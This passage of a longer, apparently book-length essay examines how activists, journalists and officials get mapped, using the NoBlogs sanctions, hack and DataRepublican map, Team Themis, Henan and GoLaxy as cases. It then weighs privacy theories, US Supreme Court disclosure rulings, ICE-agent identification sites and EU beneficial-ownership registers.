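Autistici/Inventati (A/I), a volunteer collective founded in Italy in 2001, ran NoBlogs, a free blogging platform for activists. By 2026 the collective hosted about 16,000 email addresses, 1,500 websites, 5,500 mailing lists and 10,000 blogs, according to Reddick (2026) in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*. Some of its founders were also interested in mapping. According to *The Server Called Paranoia*, an essay in the collective's defence, one early project in Florence set out to map surveillance cameras in public places.

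On 26 August 2026 the US government put A/I on its sanctions list as a terrorist entity, along with the British group Palestine Action and the pro-Palestinian network Masar Badil. It used Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush signed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The order allows the government to block the property of people who commit terrorism and of those who support them.

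The U.S. Treasury gave the government's reasons in *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* (2026). It said that A/I provided web hosting, encrypted email and chat to violent left-wing groups, and served only vetted users who shared its ideology. Treasury named one such user, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the US, Britain and the EU list as a terrorist organization. It added that the United States does not sanction people for political speech.

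The State Department made a broader case, saying militants had used the collective's services to plot violence. It cited sabotage of European rail and energy systems, attacks on American pregnancy centres that oppose abortion, and protests against a police training centre in Atlanta. Reddick points out that the department did not accuse the collective of organising any of this.

Some of the blogs did contain claims of responsibility for crimes. In May 2022, a group called Jane's Revenge used NoBlogs to take credit for an arson attack on an anti-abortion organisation in Wisconsin, the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported. A detective would have good reason to investigate whoever wrote that post. But the platform also hosted book fairs, radio programmes and researchers who document the far right, according to *US Government Designates Host of NoBlogs.org a “Global Terrorist”*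 (2026) by CrimethInc., an anarchist publisher and ally of the collective.

CrimethInc. and other critics also say the State Department confused Rose City Antifa, a Portland group, with Rose City Counterinfo, a separate project in the same city. According to The Jerusalem Post, a department fact sheet named Rose City Antifa as a user of A/I's tools and connected it to an attack on border-patrol helicopters. If the critics are right, this is an entity-resolution error like the one that put Sergio Ramirez on a terrorist list, but involving organisations. The critics are on Rose City Antifa's side, but their claim is easy to check, and the department could settle it by publishing its evidence.

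The listing took effect without a trial. The collective could ask Treasury to lift it, but companies began suspending services at once. On 28 August the American organisation that runs .org addresses suspended A/I's domain, and the collective's Italian bank, Banca Etica, suspended its account while condemning the political use of sanctions. Treasury can restrict foreign banks' access to the American financial system if they handle significant transactions for a listed entity. PayPal also blocked the collective, according to Domani's *Dagli influencer Maga agli hacker del Pentagono, tutta la storia delle sanzioni* (2026), which adds that neither Italy nor the EU had ever accused it of terrorism.

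The listing also made a link to A/I a legal risk for its American users. Treasury gave people until 25 September to wind down their dealings with the collective. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) explains that Americans who dealt with it after that could face civil or criminal penalties. A book fair in Oregon that had legally kept its website on NoBlogs for years might be committing an offence by October.

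### The hack

On 28 August, two days after the listing, someone hacked NoBlogs. The attacker changed the banner to "TRUMPBLOGS" and posted a message saying all user data had gone to the US government. A "Free Palestine" button now led to a US government page on self-deportation, according to Unicorn Riot's *Activist Blogging Platform Shuts Down After Terrorism Designation*.

An X user called AstraRCE publicised the hack two minutes after an internet archive captured the altered page. Pounds reposted the screenshot four minutes later. The Intercept's *Far-Right Hacker Touting Cyber Attacks on Leftist Sites Has Close Ties* (2026) reports that the two accounts had also been quick to celebrate hacks of Siembra NC, an immigrant-rights group, and StopICE.net, which tracks immigration agents. In those cases too, messages claimed that users' data had gone to federal agencies.

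Nobody has established who hacked NoBlogs. Neither Pounds nor AstraRCE claimed responsibility, and A/I couldn't attribute the attack. Posting quickly about a hack suggests that the poster, or a friend of theirs, knew about it in advance. Harlo Holmes, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, told The Intercept that it is very hard to prove who carried out a hack and that a small collective may lack the means to investigate.

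Whether the government has the data is also uncertain. A/I said the attacker might have obtained the blog managers' email addresses and hashed passwords. Hashing scrambles a password so it can't be read directly, but an attacker can hash millions of common passwords and look for matches. AstraRCE wrote that the government had the emails and the unscrambled passwords. Pounds replied that she could "confirm the authorities have everything that was on the NoBlogs servers". She was a Pentagon employee at the time, but no agency has confirmed her claim.

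The email addresses could matter more than anything on the blogs. A blogger who never gave away a personal detail in ten years of posts may have registered with an address that contains a surname. That single database entry could then identify the writer, without the work AI agents do to match anonymous posts to real people.

### The map

On 31 August, Pounds announced on X a searchable map of NoBlogs. In her post, which a conservative forum republished as DataRepublican (2026), *Introducing Data_Republican's interactive map*, she wrote that the "militant far-left" had spent years hiding in plain sight on a platform that powered antifa and anarchist cells. She said she had copied the whole site on her own time and for free, and needed no government funding or approval.

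The map covers more than 7,000 blogs in many countries and languages. Over 4,000 of them appear on a world map, where users can zoom in on their own city. Each blog has a category and supporting quotations. Users can click on a blog, an author or a "cell" and follow its ties one at a time. She labelled many of the blogs "operational".

The quotations are a strength because readers can compare each one with the blog it came from, but they show only that somebody wrote the words. The label "operational" and the decision to call a group of bloggers a cell are Pounds's judgments. A squat's food bank and a group planning arson could both publish a time, a place and a request for volunteers. The map also covers only about 70 per cent of the blogs A/I hosted, so the announcement's claim that it includes "every blog" can't be right. The rest may be private, empty or missing.

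Her announcement doesn't mention AI, and none of the reporting on the map establishes whether she used it. There are reasons to suspect she did. Deseret News described her earlier tools as AI tools, and one person spending ten minutes on each of 7,000 blogs would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all. But she may have started long before the sanctions or had help, and older software can sort text by keywords. She must have automated much of the work, but she hasn't disclosed how.

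The map's links to Pounds's government job are just as unclear. She belonged to the Pentagon press corps until the end of June 2026 and started work at the Pentagon in July. Her employment became public only in late August, and the department has declined to describe her duties. Nothing published so far shows that the map was official work, and she said in her announcement that it wasn't.

That distinction has legal consequences. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute allows it or the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. It doesn't stop a private citizen from keeping such records. An agency that consulted a private employee's map, without copying it, might never have to defend the map in court.

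On 6 September A/I announced that it would close after 25 years. It said its work might have legal and financial consequences for people close to it or merely connected to it. The sanctions were probably the main cause, because A/I had lost its domain and bank account three days before the map appeared. The hack added to the pressure. No account of the closure mentions a blogger who lost a job or faced arrest because of the map, though people in that position would have good reason to stay quiet.

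Anne Roth, who advises the leftist party in the German parliament on digital policy, started her blog in 2007 after the authorities accused her partner of terrorism. She told Reddick that losing access to the blog felt like someone stealing her home.

### What critics say

Pounds had published a similar map, the DSA Explorer, a few days earlier. It covers the Democratic Socialists of America, a legal political organisation, and what she called the wider "anti-imperialist solidarity network". She said it drew on more than a year of research and offered to build similar maps of "the Soros network, democracy organizations, and much more". In Raw Story's *Horror as MAGA ally gushes over tracking tool that could 'intimidate' dissenters* (2026), the journalist Max Blumenthal called the Explorer a "McCarthyite database". The writer Pedro L. Gonzalez predicted that such tools would be used to intimidate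 dissenters under the pretext of fighting terrorism.

Pounds told Newsweek that the DSA map was a "personal project" without government money or input, according to *Utah's "DataRepublican" launches socialist tracker* (Alberty, 2026). The site's long disclaimer that it may contain errors has the same weakness as ICIJ's general warnings.

David Greene, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Intercept that the government was hiring people with a history of digging up dirt to identify its enemies and "build dossiers on them". Greene was inferring the purpose of the hiring, since the Pentagon won't say what the new employees do. Separately, netzpolitik.org criticized the sanctions in *Pauschaler Terrorvorwurf* (roughly "blanket terrorism charge"; Rudl, 2026) and asked who would be next. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many security experts consider the administration's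 focus on the far left disproportionate.

Supporters of the map can point out that anti-fascists use similar methods. Researchers who published on NoBlogs helped identify people who marched at the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, where a neo-Nazi murdered a protester, and some marchers lost their jobs after activists named them. But these researchers started from an event and looked for the people who had been there, rather than mapping whoever used a web host, as Pounds did.

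### Team Themis, 2010–2011

Security companies were offering to map activists and journalists for clients well before language models. In late 2010, WikiLeaks said it had material on a large American bank, which many people assumed was Bank of America. Three companies, HBGary Federal, Palantir and Berico Technologies, pitched to the law firm Hunton & Williams under the name Team Themis.

Their slides on WikiLeaks proposed submitting fake documents and then exposing them as false, attacking its computers to identify the people who sent it documents, and encouraging disputes within the group. They also named outside supporters, including the journalist Glenn Greenwald, then at Salon, and argued that professionals like him would choose their careers over the cause if pushed. This followed the logic of link analysis, which is to find the central figure and remove him. Nothing in the slides suggested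 that Greenwald had done anything wrong.

For the same law firm, the team also drew up proposals against critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. The targets included trade unions and the liberal website ThinkProgress. HBGary Federal's chief executive, Aaron Barr, collected material from social media, and ThinkProgress later reported that the material included details of opponents' spouses and children.

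The plans became public after Barr told the Financial Times in February 2011 that he had identified leaders of Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers. He had compared the times when people logged in to its chat rooms with the times when named people were active on Facebook and Twitter. Anonymous responded by breaking into his company's systems and publishing tens of thousands of emails. According to Ars Technica, a programmer who worked with him objected in one email that he was relying on guilt by association. Members of Anonymous said that many of his names were wrong.

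The Chamber and Bank of America distanced themselves from the proposals, and no evidence has emerged that anyone carried them out. Barr resigned, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, apologised to Greenwald and cut ties with HBGary. Palantir, whose name was on a plan to put pressure on a reporter, had lent its software less than ten years earlier to the reporters investigating Daniel Pearl's murder.

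### Henan's traffic lights, 2021

In November 2021 Reuters reported that the Chinese province of Henan had commissioned a system to track journalists. The surveillance research group IPVM had found the tender, which the provincial police published in July, the same month that foreign reporters were harassed while covering deadly floods there. The technology company Neusoft won the contract in September for about 5 million yuan, then worth $782,000.

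The plan was to connect 3,000 face-recognition cameras to national and regional databases. The system would sort journalists into red, yellow and green, with red for those of most concern. It would build files from phones, social media, vehicle records, hotel stays and travel tickets, and alert police when a journalist marked red or yellow booked a trip to the province. The plan also called for tracking foreign students and migrant women without legal status.

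Reuters couldn't establish whether the system ever went into operation, so it's unknown whether any reporter was questioned or removed because of it. The plan is still the clearest of these cases, because the tender targeted people for being journalists, with no suspicion of a crime required, and booking a train ticket would have been enough to bring police attention.

### A monitoring tool and a leaked archive, 2025

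In a February 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to come from China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social-media monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool collected posts and comments from platforms including X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, searched them for discussion of Chinese politics (especially calls to attend human-rights protests), and sent reports to Chinese authorities.

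OpenAI's models helped write the tool but apparently didn't run it, since its code referred to other models, including a version of Meta's Llama that anyone can download. Banning the accounts therefore probably left the tool working, though its developers lost a programming assistant. OpenAI couldn't confirm that any authority had received the reports. The people affected would be protesters in Western countries and perhaps their relatives in China, but no individual case is known.

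Six months later, researchers at Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with origins in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy collects social-media data, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to write posts suited to each target. The documents describe work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and show that the company had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The researchers found no sign of a campaign in the United States.

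GoLaxy told The New York Times that it hadn't built bot networks or psychological profiling tools. The documents are better evidence than the denial because the company wrote them for its own use, though companies also exaggerate in their sales material. This case fits the pattern less well than the others because the American targets are mostly powerful people. Lobbyists also keep files on members of Congress, but GoLaxy's reported purpose was to manipulate the people around its targets.

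### What recurs

| Case | Known effect on the people mapped | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Team Themis | None; nobody is known to have carried out the plan | Anonymous hacked the company |
| Henan | Unknown | Police published a tender |
| Monitoring tool | Unknown | OpenAI examined its users' accounts |
| GoLaxy | Unknown; the documents describe work in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Researchers obtained internal documents |
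| NoBlogs | They lost their platform, mainly because of the sanctions | The mapmaker announced it |

The last column suggests that many similar projects remain hidden, since most of these cases came out through a hack, a leak or a customer carelessly using a chatbot run by someone else. The cases are also a poor sample for judging harm, because plans are easier to discover than their consequences.

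In several of these cases, the mapmakers went beyond the people accused of wrongdoing to those who helped or supported them. Team Themis picked out a sympathetic columnist, NSPM-7 directs investigators to funders, and the US government listed a web host. Targeting supporters is efficient, because closing one host removed thousands of blogs without anyone having to examine them. It also spreads the harm widely, because a host or funder is connected to far more innocent people than an arsonist is.

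Someone other than the eventual user often makes the map. A law firm was the intermediary between Team Themis and the companies that would benefit, Henan hired a contractor, and Pounds says she worked in her spare time. Each arrangement lets the more powerful party say that it never ordered anything, and in some cases that may be true.

AI use is confirmed in only some of these cases. AI helped write the monitoring tool and is central to GoLaxy's documents. Henan's plan relied mainly on face recognition and database matching, and Team Themis predates modern language models. Barr spent weeks trying to name the leaders of one hacker group, largely by hand, and got many of them wrong. Fifteen years later, a single engineer could publish categories for 7,000 blogs in several languages, though outsiders don't know how many of the categories are wrong.

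## What separates accountability from surveillance?

LittleSis and the map of NoBlogs both combine public material into a searchable network for a political purpose. Someone who admires one and fears the other needs a reason that would still hold if the two sides swapped targets. Writers have proposed several such reasons, mostly before language models made these maps easy to build.

### Does the information stay in its setting?

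Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that every setting, such as a clinic or a bank, has norms about what information people may collect there and how they may pass it on. Breaking either kind of norm violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

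A map can wrong someone even when every link on it is public. In the invented example, the protest organiser signed a permit application so that the city would know who was responsible for the march. A map that links that application to a donor's photograph and a mailing list's billing record uses it for a different purpose.

A setting's norms can protect wrongdoers. Mossack Fonseca's clients expected their lawyers to keep quiet, and the Panama Papers leak broke that norm. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are right unless a new flow of information better serves values such as freedom or justice, so anyone who breaks a norm has to justify doing so. Her theory doesn't settle how strong the justification must be, which is usually what people disagree about.

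### Should everyone be able to look?

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any resident can view any outdoor camera and watch the police in their own control room. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter there sticks closely to the rules because strangers may be watching.

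Brin thinks no law will keep the cameras out, because the rich and powerful will get them anyway, and a ban would only stop everyone else from using them. He also argues that criticism is the only known cure for error and that leaders hate it, so other people must be able to see what leaders do. Under his rule, the public could see the protest map, the police's copy, and who had searched that copy.

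In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that equal disclosure doesn't have equal effects. His example is a police officer who demands someone's identification and can then use it to search databases, start a file or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives the person no comparable power.

Schneier compares power to an exponent that determines what new information is worth to its holder. Suppose a citizen has a power of 1, an officer has a power of 3, and each knows two units of information about the other. The citizen's information is worth 2¹ = 2 and the officer's is worth 2³ = 8. If each then tells the other two more units, the values become 4¹ = 4 and 4³ = 64. The exchange was equal, but the gap grew from 6 to 60. Nobody can measure power in such units, so the calculation only illustrates why mutual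 openness can favour the stronger side.

*In Defense of a Transparent Society* (Brin, 2008) replied that privacy itself depends on people being able to see. Brin's usual example is a restaurant, where diners rarely stare at one another because the others would notice. That works between diners, who are roughly equals, but less well for someone whose address appears in ICE's app, because that person can't see who is looking. In practice, people can end up watched by cameras, as in Brin's second city, without being able to see who is watching, as in his first.

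Schneier's rule is that forced openness is generally good for governments and bad for ordinary people. The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers who promoted encryption from the 1990s, put it as "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful". On this view, people with less power should get more privacy.

### Watching from below

Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, wanted a more even balance between watchers and watched. The word, which they made from the French for "below" and "to watch", means observing the people or organisations that normally do the observing. Their best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, which led to a trial of the officers but no convictions in that trial. They distrusted privacy regulation, which they thought left outsiders in control of the recordings.

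Schneier describes a case in which a suspect's recording of the police changed the outcome. Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom police arrested over a shooting in 2005, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury.

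Mann and colleagues also count customers who photograph shopkeepers and passengers who photograph taxi drivers as watching from below, though neither shopkeepers nor taxi drivers have much power. In 2001 the researchers staged performances with wearable cameras in Canadian shops and streets, and the people who reacted were often front-line staff. The people who had decided to install the shops' own cameras were not there. Watching from below tends to record whoever is nearby, a problem that also arises with immigration agents.

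### Two lists the Supreme Court protected

American courts have faced the same question about lists of members and donors. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the country's leading black civil-rights organisation, the NAACP, from the state. A judge ordered the NAACP to hand over its records. It supplied nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000.

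In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. The NAACP had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became known. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, had done those things. The court held that the state was still responsible, because its order to disclose the names would lead to the private pressure.

The court also had to explain a 1928 decision that let New York demand the membership list of the Ku Klux Klan. It distinguished that case mainly by the Klan's record of violence and unlawful intimidation. So the court has never treated membership lists as always private, because what the group does matters as well as what might happen to its members.

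*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) concerned a California rule requiring charities that raised money there to give the state the names of their largest donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 a year. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the charities' filings online. The foundation, part of the conservative Koch network, showed that its supporters had faced bomb threats and stalking.

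The court struck down California's donor disclosure requirement by six votes to three. It held that the government must fit compelled disclosure closely to an important purpose, even if it doesn't have to choose the least intrusive method. California collected forms naming donors from some 60,000 charities each year to help it catch fraud, but rarely used them to start an investigation. It could instead have asked for the names when it suspected a particular charity. The dissenting judges replied that most donors faced no danger and that the court should have exempted only those who did.

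Civil-rights groups, including the NAACP's former legal arm, supported the foundation. That is some evidence that people can apply a principle to opponents, though the groups also had their own donors to protect.

### Why campaign and lobbying disclosure survives

Neither case ended the filings that reporters use for their maps. Courts still uphold much of this disclosure because it is more closely tied to public power. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a lobbying law that let Congress find out "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much".

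The main decision on campaign disclosure is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The court gave three reasons for requiring disclosure: voters learn whom a candidate may favour, publicity discourages corruption, and regulators need the records to enforce limits on donations. It also exempted groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. In 1982 it applied this exemption to excuse the Socialist Workers Party from naming its donors. In 2010 it upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*, the case better known for lifting restrictions on corporate political spending. Federal appeals courts have continued to uphold campaign disclosure since *Bonta*.

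Disclosure rules still match influence only roughly. Federal law publishes the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200 in an election cycle, and a nurse who gives $250 has very little influence. The law bars people from using those names to ask for donations or for commercial purposes, which is the kind of norm Nissenbaum has in mind, but it doesn't stop someone from adding the nurse to a map of political enemies.

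All these rulings limit what a government can compel, so they don't protect the nurse from a private mapper who scrapes or buys the same facts.

### Five questions to ask of a map

The theories and cases suggest five questions:

- **How much public power does the subject hold?** Schneier's rule depends on this, and so does the case for disclosing lobbyists' clients.
- **What can the mapper do to them?** Alabama's order was dangerous because of what would follow once the names were known.
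- **Where did the data come from?** Nissenbaum asks whether the use fits the setting in which someone gave the information, and *Bonta* whether the state needed to demand it at all.
- **Can the subject answer?** Brin's openness works only if people can see and dispute what others hold on them. Halimi couldn't.
- **Is the method open to check?** If criticism is the cure for error, outsiders need the sources and the reasoning behind each link.

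These questions can distinguish the two invented maps that had the same shape. The minister on the contract map controls public money. A reporter can only publish, and the minister can reply before publication. The protest organiser has no public power, the police can arrest him, and he may never learn that the map exists. The origin of the data doesn't distinguish the maps, since each includes one leaked record. No single question is decisive, and a map is easiest to judge when most of the answers agree.

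### Sites that identify immigration agents

Answers to this question conflict for the websites and accounts that identify US immigration agents. On 2 September 2025, StopICE.net posted a video naming a Border Patrol agent seen at raids near Los Angeles, according to The Intercept's *The Feds Want to Unmask Instagram Accounts That Identified Immigration Agents* (2025). *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) describes a larger project called ICE List. Dominick Skinner, an Irishman living in Amsterdam, started it in June 2025 and had listed 2,000 enforcement staff before a leak more than tripled the total. Its volunteers also run a wiki that links agents to specific raids and vehicles, and have sent photographs and video to New York's attorney general.

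On 28 October 2026, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaks, released a far bigger collection, a searchable archive called Icepick with records on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of DHS, ICE's parent department. Starks (2026) reported in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* that hackers calling themselves the Department of Peace said they had taken the data from a sign-on service that DHS uses. The company behind the service said it had no evidence of a breach of its systems.

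Icepick lists employees' job titles, work email addresses, phone numbers, office locations, managers and internal group memberships. The membership data is arranged like Healy's table of colonists, with employees as the rows and DHS groups as the columns. Some groups refer to Palantir software or to Mobile Fortify, a facial-recognition app. Manríquez notes that belonging to one of these groups doesn't show that someone used the tool on anyone.

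The argument for these sites is that they help hold agents accountable. Agents have made arrests in masks, from unmarked cars and without name tags, so families sometimes couldn't tell who had taken a relative. People who can't identify an officer will struggle to complain or sue. FlokiNET, the Icelandic company that hosts Icepick, told DHS's contractor ZeroFox that the archive describes people exercising public authority, not their private lives. *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (Starks, 2026) quotes FlokiNET's argument that "Journalists cannot report on an agency whose personnel are structurally unknowable." Reporters have already used the group lists to write about ICE staff attached to military commands.

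The case against publicly identifying agents is safety. ICE's chief, Todd Lyons, defended masks as protection for officers and their families, and ZeroFox warned of harassment, stalking and physical harm. Tom Homan, the White House border official, condemned the leak because of the risk to agents, according to Tech Times UK's *41,000 US Homeland Security Workers Exposed in Major Hack* (2026). The danger is real. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that track agents. Those apps report agents' locations rather than their identities.

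In *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, the philosopher David Douglas divides doxing, the release of someone's identifying information, into three kinds. The first reveals who an anonymous person is, the second reveals where to find them, and the third reveals something that discredits them. He thinks naming can be justified when people use anonymity to escape responsibility for wrongdoing, but he opposes publishing locations because others may use them to attack the person. By that standard, naming the officer in a raid video is easier to defend than posting a home address. Icepick's office locations fall between the two.

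Neither side's argument fits the whole archive. FlokiNET's reasoning applies to officers who arrest people. But in an early count by Unicorn Riot, ICE, including its investigations branch, accounted for only about 10,000 of the records, or 24 per cent. About 21,300 belonged to Customs and Border Protection, and 6,200 to the agency that decides visa and citizenship applications. Starks found cybersecurity staff in the data, along with some managers who had left years before. The data also identifies officials who oversee undercover operations, and publishing even the names of people in that work may endanger them.

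ZeroFox told FlokiNET that the listed people's duties didn't matter, only that the data was stolen and identified real people. That argument is too broad, because the Panama Papers were also stolen data that identified real people.

### Unmasking the people behind the accounts

The government has meanwhile tried to map its critics. On 4 September 2025, DHS subpoenaed Meta for information on six Southern California Instagram accounts, including StopICE.net. Like ICE's own subpoenas, this one didn't need a judge's approval. Government lawyers said in court that the government uses such demands to investigate threats to officers or interference with their work, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Orders Silicon Valley To Unmask Anti-ICE Accounts*. ACLU NorCal's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users* says DHS had also threatened to prosecute people who posted footage of agents,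 which the department called doxing.

Court orders stopped Meta from handing over the details of two of the account holders. One of them, an activist, told The Intercept (2025) that they could now sleep without worrying about agents at the door. DHS withdrew the subpoena that November.

EFF, the digital-rights group where David Greene works, has collected other cases, including those of a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a federal prosecutor and 11 Reddit users who had criticised ICE. The government often withdrew its demand once somebody fought it, which protected that user but left no ruling that could protect others.

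EFF found from government documents that Meta privately told ICE the agency lacked legal authority to unmask a Pennsylvania account called MontCo Community Watch, but told the people running the account that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They got help from the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, and ICE withdrew its demand. Other companies didn't wait, including T-Mobile, which disclosed data on the Minnesota journalist Georgia Fort the day it received the demand.

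Since then prosecutors have turned to grand juries, which investigate in secret. *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the ACLU has found at least 35 subpoenas from one inquiry, which prosecutors call Investigation 18. In November 2026 four anonymous users asked a federal judge to intervene, and their lawyers say the government is abusing the grand jury process (ABC News, *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics*, 2026).

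Some of the users did more than criticise. One account on X, "podslurp", had posted already public address information about an ICE officer. Investigators can reasonably ask whether such a post was part of a threat, but that reason for investigating doesn't apply to the man who sent an email.

| Question | Raid video naming an agent | Icepick | Subpoenas for account holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the people identified | Can detain people | Ranges from arresting officers to office staff | No public office in most known cases |
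| What the mapper can do | Publicise the agent's name | Publicise 41,000 names | Question, search and prosecute |
| Source of the data | Filming of officers at work | Hackers, by their own account | Legal demands to companies |
| Chance to answer | The agency can respond publicly | DHS can respond, but not correct every copy | Good if the company warns the user in time |
| Open to check | Viewers can watch the video, but not always confirm the name | Anyone can search it, but group names are easy to misread | Grand jury work is secret |

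The video does best, provided the name is right. The subpoenas do worst on power and consequences, although users who hear about them in time can go to court. Icepick can't be judged as a whole because the answers differ from record to record.

### Where the questions fail

A person's power varies with the situation. A deportation officer has enormous power over someone he is arresting, almost none over immigration policy, and no official power when he collects his children from school. What someone did with public authority on a particular occasion is therefore a better measure than how powerful he is. It supports naming the officer in connection with a raid but not publishing his home address, though it doesn't settle whether a clerk who processed the paperwork belongs on the map. A visible badge number would meet part of the need for accountability, since a court could trace it without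 the officer's name being public. That helps only if the agency and the courts take complaints seriously.

Each side also calls its own targets powerful. Pounds says she is exposing a militant network, and Alabama claimed the NAACP was doing the state's citizens irreparable harm. In ProPublica's *Info Wars*, an anti-fascist known as Fallon, who identified neo-Nazis, says nothing is more ethical than doing so. She had rules, such as never exposing minors and preferring three recent proofs of an address, but she alone decided who counted as a Nazi. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica the tactic was dangerous whichever side used it, because it encourages people to punish each other outside the law.

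Mapmakers can be required to name the specific power each person on the map holds. Anyone can check whether a person can make arrests or award public contracts, but "influence" or "part of the network" could describe almost everybody. This requirement would exclude most of the bloggers on NoBlogs, but it would also miss a billionaire donor who holds no office and may have more say over a law than most legislators.

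Sincerity doesn't make a mapper accurate, either. After the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, people online misidentified a marcher in an Arkansas engineering shirt as Kyle Quinn, who worked in engineering at the university there. The abuse drove Quinn into hiding for a weekend. Douglas would make whoever names the wrong person responsible for correcting the error, but nobody in an anonymous crowd can be held to that.

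Copying is the biggest problem with asking what the mapper can do, because other people may use the map too. Aleph can turn away someone who applies for its restricted files. Distributed Denial of Secrets released a version of Icepick that anyone can run on a laptop, so a reporter, a stalker and a drug cartel can all have it. A registrar took the site's original address offline, but the archive was back at another address the same day. ICE List says it will add enforcement staff from Icepick only after confirming them, but nobody else with the file has to do the same.

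Maps of critics can spread in the same way. The Intercept reported that after the hack of StopICE.net, Pounds claimed the FBI and ICE had received the names, passwords, phone numbers and exact locations of more than 100,000 users. If that is true, immigration agents can now search for the people who signed up to watch them. Anyone who publishes or even stores a map therefore has to consider what the most dangerous person who might obtain it could do with it.

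## Who may look up the real owners of companies?

A government that puts a list of company owners online can't control who copies it, just as Icepick's publishers can't control who copies Icepick. In 2015 the EU told member states to set up ownership registers and show them to members of the public who had a good reason to look. It opened the registers to everyone in 2018, then went back to requiring a reason after a court ruling in 2022. Each of these policies was an access norm, a rule on who may use certain data, for what purpose and under what checks. The registers held much the same information throughout, so they are the fullest test so far of how much an access norm matters.

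A beneficial-ownership register lists companies' beneficial owners, usually anyone with at least a quarter of the shares or votes. Under the 2018 rules, the public could see at least each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake. Banks want this information because they must identify a company's real owners before opening its account, and police want it for tracing money. Open Ownership's *Effective access to beneficial ownership information* also names regulators, reporters and researchers, who have used registers to investigate rigged public contracts and sanctions evasion.

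In the invented contract map, a reporter needed a leaked file to learn that the lobbyist owned the shell company, but an accurate public register would have shown the same thing. In 2018, the Czech branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International found the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, listed in a Slovak register as the beneficial owner of Agrofert, a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) cites the case as proof that outsiders can expose a conflict of interest from open records alone.

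### Two complaints from Luxembourg

The 2018 law let member states hide an owner's details in exceptional cases, such as a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or fraud. The case note *CJEU* (Zigo, 2023) describes two companies that asked Luxembourg's register to hide their owners. One was a property company whose owner, called WM by the court, often travelled to unstable countries with high crime for his job as an executive. The company said publicity would endanger him and his family. The other company, Sovim, did not claim danger but argued that showing its owner to the public violated the rights to private life and data protection. The register refused both requests, both companies sued, and the Luxembourg court sent questions to the EU's highest court.

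The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022) sided with Sovim on 22 November 2022. The reasoning went in steps:

1. Publishing the data interferes with private life, even though it concerns business.
2. The interference is serious. An unlimited number of people can learn about an owner's finances, and they can keep the data and pass it on.
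3. The aim, preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, is important enough to justify even serious interference, and public access helps to achieve it.
4. But public access is not strictly necessary. The earlier rule had admitted people with a legitimate interest, meaning a reason connected with fighting these crimes. The European Commission said such an interest was hard to define, and the judges replied that this was no reason to let everybody in.
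5. Nor is it proportionate, because opening the registers intruded much more than the earlier rule without enough extra benefit to make up for it.

Giovanni Pitruzzella, the advocate general who advised the court, disagreed with the judges on step 2. He had thought the interference fairly mild because the published details were few and not very sensitive. The judges gave more weight to the profile someone could build from those details, showing a person's wealth and the industries and countries where they had invested. Because they ruled for Sovim, they never had to decide whether WM was in danger.

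A weakness in step 5 is that the court compared open registers with the earlier rule as written, not with the access that countries set up under it. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* describes that access as ineffective. Many reporters and campaigners couldn't get access, or couldn't use the information they got. If the judges had compared open registers with that experience, the extra benefit of openness would have looked larger.

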